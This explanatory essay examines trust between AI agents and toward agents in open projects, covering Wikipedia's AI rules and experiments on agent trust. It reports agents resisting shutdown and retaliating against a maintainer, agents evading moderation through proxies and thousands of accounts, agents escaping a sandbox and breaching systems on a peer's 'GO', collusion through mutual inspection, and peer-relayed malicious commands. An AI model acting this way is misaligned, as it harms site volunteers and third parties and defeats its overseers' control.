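Researchers saw the problem of disposable names in multi-agent systems long before language models. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes an agent that sells poor goods, leaves as soon as the buyer has paid and rejoins under a new identity. Today's AI agents make this easier and add some difficulties that human strangers rarely cause.

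Memory is the simplest of these. An agent that starts every session without records cannot play tit for tat, because it does not know what the other party did last time. The same cheat can exploit it every session. Even occasional forgetting matters. If two agents have a 90% chance of meeting again and the wronged agent has a 70% chance of remembering, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, just below the required 2/3. The agent's owner can fix this by keeping a log outside the model.

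A good record in such a log does little to predict what an agent will do next if its owner has since replaced its model, rewritten its instructions or connected it to new tools, all of which can happen under the same name. The agent's incentives may stay the same, however, if the owner would lose money or customers when the agent cheated. So it makes more sense to attach a reputation to the owner than to the agent, although a buyer would also want to know when the agent had changed.

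Copies of an agent raise a similar problem. If each copy has a separate name, the owner can let one misbehave without damaging the reputations of the others. A shared name means one hijacked copy can ruin the reputation of the rest, but it also gives the owner a strong reason to supervise them all.

An owner who runs thousands of agents can also easily carry out a Sybil attack. People used to have to write a false identity's messages themselves, but a language model can now give each account its own style and history. Issuing one certificate per agent would not prevent this, because the owner could start more agents. Friedman and Resnick's remedy would have to limit the number of names per responsible person or company. Several proposals for identifying agents try to link each agent to someone who can be held accountable.

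### Agents that read each other's code

Software has an advantage over human strangers because its owner can let others inspect it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows that this can make cooperation rational in a single meeting, without memory, reputation or a lasting name.

Two owners each submit a short program to choose a move for them, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3 points. An owner who submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 1 point. Tennenholtz called the pair a program equilibrium because neither owner can gain by switching.

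The rule is fragile, because a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that usually simulates how the other program would act towards it and does the same. It has a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can find a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with them. Two of these programs cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. None of these programs makes cooperation inevitable, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

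Today's AI models are very different from these short programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may be able to question another model without seeing inside it, or may know only which company made it. Even with full access, the agent would see billions of numbers, and nobody can yet use them to prove how the model will respond to every message. Two copies of the same model may also behave differently if their instructions differ. And an agent that receives a program to inspect still needs some assurance that the other party is actually running it.

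More practically, agents could write short programs for a particular deal and run them on a computer that both sides trust. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others were deceptive, so an agent would have to understand a program before relying on it.

Mutual inspection can also help agents cooperate when they shouldn't. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. Cooperation here represented collusion, such as two agents keeping quiet when they are supposed to report each other's misconduct. So a company that lets its agents inspect their peers to make honest trade safer may also make it easier for them to deceive the company.

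## Do open projects extend good faith to AI agents?

Open projects mostly still assume that people mean well, but many are now unwilling to let AI agents contribute on the same terms. The English Wikipedia requires approval for bots and has prohibited most AI-written article text since March 2026. Editors defend these rules mainly by arguing that agents can produce large amounts of unreliable text, which is a problem even if everyone involved means well. Agents have also appeared on small wikis and in software projects, where far fewer people are available to check what they do.

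### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles. The agent behind the account listed "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" as its work in a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, describes "Long Bets" as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's.

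Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed the account first and contacted it, and it immediately admitted to being an AI agent. Its operator had built it with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without constant supervision. The agent then added a notice to its user page, saying that an AI agent ran the account and promising to verify its sources.

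One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features and stop the agent, which then stopped posting. An administrator named Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running a bot without approval. The block came before Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text, which editors adopted on 20 March. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) confirms this order, but some news reports mention the ban first, which makes it look like the reason for the block.

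Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked TomWikiAssist about its purpose on its talk page, and the agent replied at length and named its operator. Another editor tried the stop string again, but this time it didn't work. The agent responded with a complaint accusing the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and of harassment for trying to shut it down. It also called questions about its operator's identity a personal attack. Because the agent was blocked, it could not take the complaint to the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked an uninvolved editor to consider doing so. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

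In a 12 March post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent called the block "Fair" but objected that editors had barely mentioned its edits and had asked who was behind them. Those questions were reasonable, because somebody has to be able to stop a faulty bot and answer for its mistakes, and asking who that is doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. The insult is harder to defend. The second attempt to shut the agent down was also strange, because editors had just asked it for information they could not easily get elsewhere.

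The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent. Jacobs had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent chose the articles and edited them without human approval. Jacobs explained that Wikipedia lacked important material and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. According to Gizmodo, he also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so its indignant posts are poor evidence of what an agent does unprompted.

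If Jacobs's explanation is true, he acted in good faith as Wikipedia defines it, because he wanted to improve the encyclopedia, even though he neglected to ask permission. Wikipedia could also easily tolerate the episode, since the agent used one account, its edits stayed in the public page histories, and reviewers noticed it within days. Editors spent more effort on the argument than on the articles. The agent claimed to have been editing for weeks and "at scale", but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to that same week and reports that it edited at a human pace.

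### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, to the administrators' noticeboard. The Wikipedian, the only available account of the case, reports that it had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes. It stopped when challenged, and an administrator blocked it.

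TomWikiAssist said what it was as soon as somebody asked, and argued with editors in public. HermeneuticMind ignored repeated warnings and hid its connection behind a proxy. This is much better evidence of bad faith than failing to fill in a form, although someone might use a proxy for privacy, and an agent might ignore warnings because nobody programmed it to read them. Editors did not have to decide which explanation was right, because the conduct justified a block either way.

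They also didn't have to decide whether the account was really an agent. In a long discussion of AI agents that began in mid-February, one editor argued that Wikipedians should respond the same way to an agent and a human pretending to be one. That editor also thought anyone in the discussion could build an agent to edit Wikipedia undetected. If so, the two known cases reveal little about how agents usually behave, because an undetected agent would not have appeared on the noticeboard. ForkLog quotes a similar remark that editors were very fortunate TomWikiAssist had operated openly.

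### What Wikipedia's rules require

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but a human must supervise each one and get approval for it. The operator describes the task, and reviewers usually ask for a trial run before deciding. Human editors can usually start without approval. The approval rule for bots is much older than language models. It exists because even a well-meant program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anybody notices.

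Some editors argued in the February discussion that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that the rule was written for fast, high-volume programs, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. The community has therefore added rules about the text itself, which apply whether an agent saves it or a person pastes it in.

| Date | Rule on the English Wikipedia |
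|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may quickly delete articles that are obviously AI-generated and that no human has reviewed |
| November 2025 | Editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch |
| March 2026 | Editors may not use language models to generate or rewrite article text, apart from limited copyediting and translation |

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. A rule from August 2025 lets administrators skip the discussion when an article shows clear signs of AI generation, as they already could for vandalism and pure advertising. Typical signs include invented references and phrases addressed to a chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". An editor who leaves that phrase in may mean well but has evidently not read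 the article carefully.

The November guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, did not cover AI-written additions to existing articles. The March rule closed this large gap. According to Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. The exception for an editor's own writing soon narrowed. A copy of the guideline from 22 March allowed "refinements", but the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), from 27 March, allowed only "basic copyedits".

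Quartz reports that the vote was 40 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, which would be consistent with 42 people voting. That would be about one in a thousand of the site's 40,000 regular contributors, so the strong agreement among those who took part is limited evidence of what other contributors think. The German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February by a majority of almost two-thirds.

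Editors had rejected a ban in 2023 as too harsh, partly because AI tools made some of them more productive. Lebleu, who proposed the March rule, had expected the community to remain divided but told 404 Media that "the mood was shifting" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). Reports to administrators about AI text had been increasing for months and were overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. In April, after a day of talking to Wikipedians, the lawyer Luis Villa wrote that they experienced AI as an "outright high-volume assault" (Villa, 2026).

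### Do the rules withdraw good faith?

Wikipedia justifies its guideline on writing articles with large language models on the grounds that AI-generated text often violates the site's core content policies. This concern is about reliability, and would matter even if everyone who used a language model meant well. The guideline also protects people under suspicion. Because some humans write like language models, editors need evidence beyond style before imposing sanctions, and should consider the contributor's recent edits and whether the text meets content policies. The guideline therefore keeps the presumption of good faith towards contributors while adding a presumption against AI-generated text.

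Scale is the other main reason. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human, even a human using a language model. Suppose a newcomer writes one article a week and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check its sources. If an agent wrote 50 such articles a day, checking them would take 25 hours. Reviewers would fall behind even if the agent's articles were better on average than the newcomer's.

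The earlier threshold for trusting a stranger left out the time it takes to check contributions. If a good contribution is worth 10 and the time volunteers spend checking it is worth 12, editors lose 2 on every contribution, even when all the contributors mean well. More evidence of good intentions can't solve that problem. Wikipedia's essay on large language models similarly describes an informal social contract in which editors work hard on their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Language models have made it much easier to break that contract without noticing.

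A human beginner's first article may also take more time to check than it is worth. But the beginner may learn from the reviewer and later review other people's work, so it is reasonable to spend that time. Correcting an agent has the same benefit only if its operator changes the agent or its instructions in response.

The rule excludes some contributions that would have helped. The March guideline makes no exception for an agent with a record of accurate, well-sourced articles, so the presumption against its text cannot be rebutted, unlike the presumption of good faith. Editors can defend this on practical grounds, because they would have to check the articles to establish the record, and the rule exists partly to spare them that work. That defence would weaken if reliable tools could check citations with little effort. Wikipedia might then do better to approve individual agents for writing,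 as it already approves bots for other tasks.

### Objections to the ban

Jacobs called the treatment of his agent an "overreaction". According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he also thought the community was burying its head in the sand. He has a point, because AI-written text will keep arriving whatever the rules are, and some of it will be good. But he did not use Wikipedia's approval process, which would have tested his claim that the agent could do a decent job.

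Other critics want a stricter ban, including David Lovett, a veteran editor, who told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but thought it was too lenient. The copyediting exception does depend on editors noticing when a model has changed their meaning, and the guideline warns that models can do this without being asked.

A more practical objection is that editors cannot enforce the ban consistently. Information Age points out that the guideline did not set out how to enforce it, and Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that detection is unreliable and that less closely watched pages are especially exposed. A Princeton University study estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new articles from August 2024 were AI-generated. Suppose that share still held, and that a detector caught 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 5%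 of human ones. Among 1,000 new articles, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 48. An editor who trusted the detector would accuse more innocent people than guilty ones, which is a good reason why the guideline requires other evidence.

Weak enforcement also gives operators a reason to hide their agents, because an agent that discloses what it is can easily be blocked, while an undisclosed one may keep editing for months. TomWikiAssist is not a clear example, since reviewers had flagged its writing before it disclosed anything, but an operator who read about the case could easily conclude that disclosure is a mistake. Operators of ordinary bots can get approval in return for disclosure, but since March Wikipedia has offered nothing equivalent for agents that write articles.

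Even so, a rule that people can break in secret may be worth having. It tells honest editors what the community expects, and once reviewers have identified AI text, they can remove it without arguing about each sentence. Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste in text carrying hidden traces of a major chatbot. The warning appears before anybody has accused them, so someone who didn't know the rule can stop. The software won't detect the text if a determined operator removes the traces. Lebleu discussed what was still going undetected in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), published seven months after the ban.

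### Thousands of edits on a dormant wiki

DseWiki, a German-language site about programming, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when AI agents began using it as a message board in May 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, a report by independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, counted roughly 18,000 posts by agents across several sites, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki. Some news reports give a figure of more than 15,000, which eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* traces to Reuters. The day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis in this way (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

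The timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, shows how little one moderator could do. Agents started posting lists of links on 24 May, and the moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or one every 47 seconds, day and night. Checking them at 30 seconds each would have taken 108 hours. While the moderator deleted pages, the agents made backup copies. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that it stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that the company had shut the agents down.

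DseWiki had the same basic defences as Wikipedia, and the researchers were later able to rebuild the deleted pages from its page history. But almost nobody was watching the site, and the agents worked much faster than the person cleaning up. A limit on edits per account would have done little, since SiliconANGLE reports that the agents used more than 3,700 names, averaging fewer than five posts each. Limiting edits by network might have worked better, because about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service.

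The idea of good faith is hard to apply here. The agents do not seem to have been trying to damage an encyclopedia or promote a product, but they weren't trying to improve the wiki either. They used it for their own tasks and treated the moderator's deletions as an obstacle. Undoing an edit on a wiki normally shows the editor that other people object, and a well-meaning newcomer will usually stop or ask why. The agents noticed the deletions and carried on. By then there was ample evidence against presuming that they meant to help, but there were too few people to act on it.

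Other small sites had milder versions of the same problem. Agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, according to Fortune (2026). Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, but most of the finds are a handful of posts and much of the evidence is unconfirmed. For most of the newly discovered sites, nobody has established which company ran the agents, so a teacher who can delete 30 edits in an afternoon still has no obvious way to find out whom to ask to stop.

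### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

These discoveries led the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own sites. In a statement of 5 October 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation reported activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. None of the edits was on a page that general readers would see, and almost all were tests in "sandbox" practice areas. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considered these edits potentially malicious. Nobody had sought the approval that bots need. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts.

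A test edit in a sandbox is good practice for a human newcomer, so most of the agents' edits would have given an editor no reason to suspect harm. The settings changes are different, but the foundation had to investigate before it could connect either kind of edit to a likely operator. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, on how difficult that work was. She was also concerned about what could have happened, although her team found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data or used them to coordinate agents.

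The agents' reading caused more trouble than their editing. They made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. Wikipedia's defences against bad edits don't help, because a page view leaves nothing to revert. Each request looks harmless on its own, and the foundation pays for the servers whatever the visitor's intentions. In 2025 it had already reported a 50% rise in bandwidth use since 2024, driven by bots.

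The foundation asked AI companies to make their agents easy for non-profit sites to identify, so that the sites could choose how to deal with them. It did not ask the companies to keep their agents away altogether. The request would give an honest operator a way to earn trust, but it would not help with operators who ignore it. Greig reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

### A rejected change to matplotlib

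Software projects usually review a change before accepting it, so they depend less than Wikipedia does on undoing damage afterwards. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the maintainers wanted a human who understood the change to be responsible for it. They had also reserved the task for beginners, as a simple way to learn how the project worked.

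The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened. Shambaugh replied that people and agents were still developing norms for dealing with one another. He said he would extend the agent some grace and hoped for the same in return. The agent later apologised. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh.

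Shambaugh came closer to Wikipedia's norm than the agent did. He gave a reason for rejecting the work without guessing at the agent's motives. The agent ignored that reason and invented one that made him look bad. If it had assumed good faith, it could have asked whether another task was open to it, or accepted the decision.

The proposed code was never a danger to matplotlib, since closing the pull request took a moment. But the maintainers could not remove a post about Shambaugh from someone else's website, and an accusation can harm a person long after an apology. An agent's apology is weak evidence about its future conduct unless its operator has changed something. The case resembles harassment on Wikipedia's discussion pages more than a bad edit to an article, because most of the potential harm was to a person and no one on the project could undo it.

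### Vouching for newcomers

Some software projects now require a known person to vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for this called Vouch in February 2026. A project keeps a public list of people it trusts, and the software can automatically close proposals from anyone not on it. Maintainers can also denounce people to keep them out, and projects can use one another's lists. Hashimoto reasoned that writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to discourage most people who did not understand the code, and that AI tools have removed that barrier.

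This is a clear departure from assuming good faith because it treats newcomers as unproven until somebody vouches for them, though it doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. A maintainer who receives 40 AI-written proposals a week and can review ten may have little choice, since reading the other 30 would take time from the people most likely to stay. But Wikipedia's experience suggests that many capable newcomers who know nobody in the project will leave instead of looking for a sponsor. A project can lose fewer of them by making the first step easy, for example by vouching for anyone who introduces themselves and explains in their own words what they want to change.

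Recommendations can also be abused in the way Douceur described, with a few accepted identities admitting many more. Projects can limit this by letting only maintainers vouch, or by reviewing everyone a person has recommended when one of them causes trouble. Neither precaution would have stopped Jia Tan, whose useful early changes to XZ Utils would have earned a place on almost any list of trusted contributors. A trusted contributor can also let an agent do the work without telling anyone, though the maintainers would at least know whom to ask about it.

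## Can AI agents tell which other agents to trust?

Some AI agents can tell which other agents to trust, but most models sometimes trust too much and sometimes too little. In experiments, agents have carried out harmful requests from peers, revealed more than a task required, and believed liars even when other agents contradicted them. Groups of agents have also missed the right answer when each member knew something the others didn't, and some models keep paying to check partners who have never failed. Making an agent more or less trusting in general reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

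### Harmful requests from peers

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents would install malicious software on the computers they ran on. They used 18 models available by July 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harmful command came from a user, from a document the agent looked up to answer an innocent question, or from another agent that had read such a document.

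| Source of the command | Models that carried it out at least once |
|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| A peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

A model counted as vulnerable if it obeyed even once in up to 18 attempts, so these percentages are not success rates. Five models obeyed the user even though they had recognised the command as malicious.

The comparison between peers and other sources depends on only three models. Llama 4 refused the command when it came from either the user or the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused it only when it came from the document. All three carried it out when a peer agent asked. The other 15 obeyed both the user and the document, so their results aren't evidence that they trusted peers more.

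The researchers also gave the second agent the job of carrying out the first one's instructions, which made the "peer" more like a principal. And the command arrived without the surrounding text that might have alerted a model reading it in a document. So the experiment may show that models miss a harmful command more easily when it comes from another agent, and not that they especially trust other AI systems.

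The result also depended on the agent's tools. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models with a tool meant only for checking network connections. The peer's request then failed because the second agent took only the network address it needed from it. With a more flexible tool, all three models carried out the request again.

Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them. But an incident in July 2026 suggests that the problem remains. During security tests, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) describes how the agents communicated through a makeshift message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm outside systems without authorisation.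 When a second agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. Even if the second agent meant well, it had no authority to approve anything.

### What a trusting agent gives away

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treated trust as a number they could set. In each conversation, one agent held sensitive information and another needed help with a task. For example, a project manager's agent might ask what a team costs to plan a budget. The total payroll would be enough, so including names and individual salaries would reveal too much.

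The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 separate conversations across 19 scenarios and measured how often the first agent revealed more than the task required. These are the rates for four models running on the same agent software:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
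| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Some increase was almost inevitable, because the trust setting controlled how strictly the agent checked requests and how much detail it gave. The more informative findings are the size of the increase and that agents sometimes revealed too much even at the lowest setting. The experiment does not show how much an agent would choose to trust a stranger. The surrounding software also affected how much agents revealed. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek revealed too much in 12% of conversations on one system and 38% on another.

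Xu and colleagues also report that agents completed more tasks when trust was higher. This is plausible, since an agent that refuses every request can't help anyone. However, the success rates they give for Llama 3 (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its exposure rates, so the evidence that trust improved collaboration is much weaker than the evidence that it exposed information.

The models in that study are now old, but newer work has found similar oversharing. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), an adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one weekday. Each request looked harmless, but the combined answers revealed the professor's whole week. The professor's agent also named the calendar events in every run, when "busy" or "free" would have been enough. An agent that judges each request separately is easy to exploit this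 way, even if it would refuse a request for the full calendar.

### One liar among four scouts

An agent also has to decide whether to believe what its peers report. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude models could spot a liar without being warned that there might be one. A "listener" agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts that each reported part of the truth, though one of them lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

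Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar once its reports have clashed with those of two other scouts. Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the north road and 50 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 60 for the north road and the liar reports 20. The average is about 47, so an agent that trusts everyone takes the slower south road, while an agent that has learned to ignore the liar gets 60 and goes north.

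Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Claude Mythos 5, the best model, stayed near 0.85, but the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 an agent would get by guessing between two routes. Newer models generally came closer to detecting the liar perfectly.

To follow "Learn who lies", the listener only has to keep track of who contradicted whom, much as a Wikipedia editor can compare a contributor's edits without knowing their motives. But the policy depends on most scouts being honest and on the liar keeping the same name. Someone who controlled three of the four scouts could make the honest one look like the liar. A liar could also report accurately until a decision mattered, which isn't tested when liars lie at a fixed rate.

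Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave agents a harder problem. Five agents had to work out where an object was after several moves, and each had seen only some of the moves. The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three recent models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. When all five agents were honest, most of the group reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two agents who had seen the last move lied about it, the figure fell to 14.2%.

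The other witness told the truth in both versions. The remaining agents mentioned the two witnesses about equally often, but by the last round 70.7% of their statements supported the liar's account and 25.4% the honest witness's. Even if it is impossible to tell which of two conflicting witnesses is lying, that doesn't explain why the agents favoured the liar by almost three to one.

One possible reason is that some of the lies were compatible with the truthful witness's account. In a third of the stories, the liar invented another move after the real last one. An agent that assumed both witnesses were honest could conclude that the truthful one had missed this move, and accept the liar's answer. These stories did the most damage. Good faith towards both witnesses should have led the agents to ask whether anyone else had seen the extra move.

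The lie also kept misleading the group after the liar left. In a version with GPT-5.5, the liar gave its account and left before the discussion began. The group was right 46.7 percentage points less often than when the same agent left without giving an account. Honest agents kept repeating the lie, much as honest editors had translated Zhemao's invented history into other languages. Yan and colleagues ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, so they might do better with more reasoning.

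### Labels and good records

Agents also rely on signs of trustworthiness that are easy to fake. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that divided work among four others, one of which had a risky goal. These coordinators included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Even when another agent contradicted the risky one, the coordinator acted on the risky agent's response in 72% of cases on average. Swapping the labels that showed which agents came from the coordinator's own model family nearly tripled how often it obtained the risky response.

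A coordinator may have good reasons to prefer a model it knows, but a label is poor evidence of which model is behind it. Zhemao's claim to have a doctorate had a similar effect on Wikipedia. The systems that acted on the risky response most often tended to end with the least harm, so the 72% figure doesn't mean that most runs ended in harm.

A good record can mislead agents as well. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tested frauds that first earn a coding agent's trust and then exploit it. One model fell for them 25% of the time, and the newer GLM-5.3-Flash 67.9% of the time, so models that are more capable in general don't necessarily judge better whom to trust. According to the study, models can treat information that passes a check as permission to act. Jia Tan's early changes to XZ Utils also passed review, but that wasn't evidence that Tan should be allowed to publish the software alone.

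### When no one else knows the decisive facts

Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which a group succeeds only if it listens to a member who knows something the others don't. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts everyone knows favor the wrong choice, and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so it looks like a bad choice. One agent alone knows that the river has almost reached the bridge to West City, and another alone knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts that count against the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the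 right choice, but the group can find that out only by combining what its members know.

In Anthropic's version, groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

| Model | Groups in which most members chose the right option |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Other Claude models tested | 17–36% |

A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. With most of the models, groups were right less often than the 50% they would have scored by tossing a coin, because the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong option and discussion didn't correct the mistake often enough.

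A group can miss a decisive fact because the agent that has it doesn't mention it or because the others don't believe it, so the agents' mistakes don't necessarily show that they trusted each other too little. Li and colleagues separated these two causes in tests on older models. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, they then made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

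These agents usually believed the decisive facts once they heard them. The main problem was that nobody mentioned them, and some agents simply agreed with the first plausible suggestion. An agent that keeps quiet because everyone else seems sure may be trusting the majority too much. Anthropic's results are good evidence that groups fail to use what their members know, but weaker evidence that agents distrust a claim that only one agent makes, because Anthropic did not report the same check on its own models.

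Human groups have similar trouble. A 2012 meta-analysis described in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, people were right 38.5% of the time after a discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after a discussion and 73.3% with all the facts, so it was better than people at using complete information but worse at gathering it from a group.

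### Paying to check reliable partners

Clearer evidence that agents trust each other too little comes from how often they check each other's work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had agents play a series of games in which a team of four needed a four-part password to escape. Each agent knew one part and could pay a coin to check another. An agent that offered a wrong password died, but if nobody offered a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three players ran on the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script.

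When the scripted player was always right, four of the six models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) learned to check much less, making about 60–85% fewer checks than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 checks a game to 5.7. It did worst in every scenario in which the scripted player sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from indecision rather than trusting a wrong answer. The game was designed to punish hesitation, so constant checking could be more sensible elsewhere.

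After a player failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at that player, while the two Claude models checked the whole team more. Focusing on the player who failed usually takes fewer checks, but checking everybody could make sense if the teammates are copies of one model and may share its faults. Two failures close together caused more lasting suspicion in the Claude models than two far apart.

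All six of those models now have newer versions, but excessive checking persists. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven recent models on 324 tasks with imperfect partners. Each task had three stages and gave the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every stage. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of tasks. The other models did so in 56.5–81.5%.

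In 32 tasks, the best first move was to skip an optional check. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one anyway in 29 of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one task, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. In other tasks, even a free check would have been worthless, because no result could have changed what the agent should do next.

Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 tasks, the best first move had a slightly worse immediate result but gave the agent information that improved its later decisions. Sol chose that move every time, and Sonnet 5 chose it only once. Chu and Huang's tasks are easier than dealing with real strangers in one important respect, because the agent is told how likely a partner is to be reliable.

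### Why one dial for trust can't fix both problems

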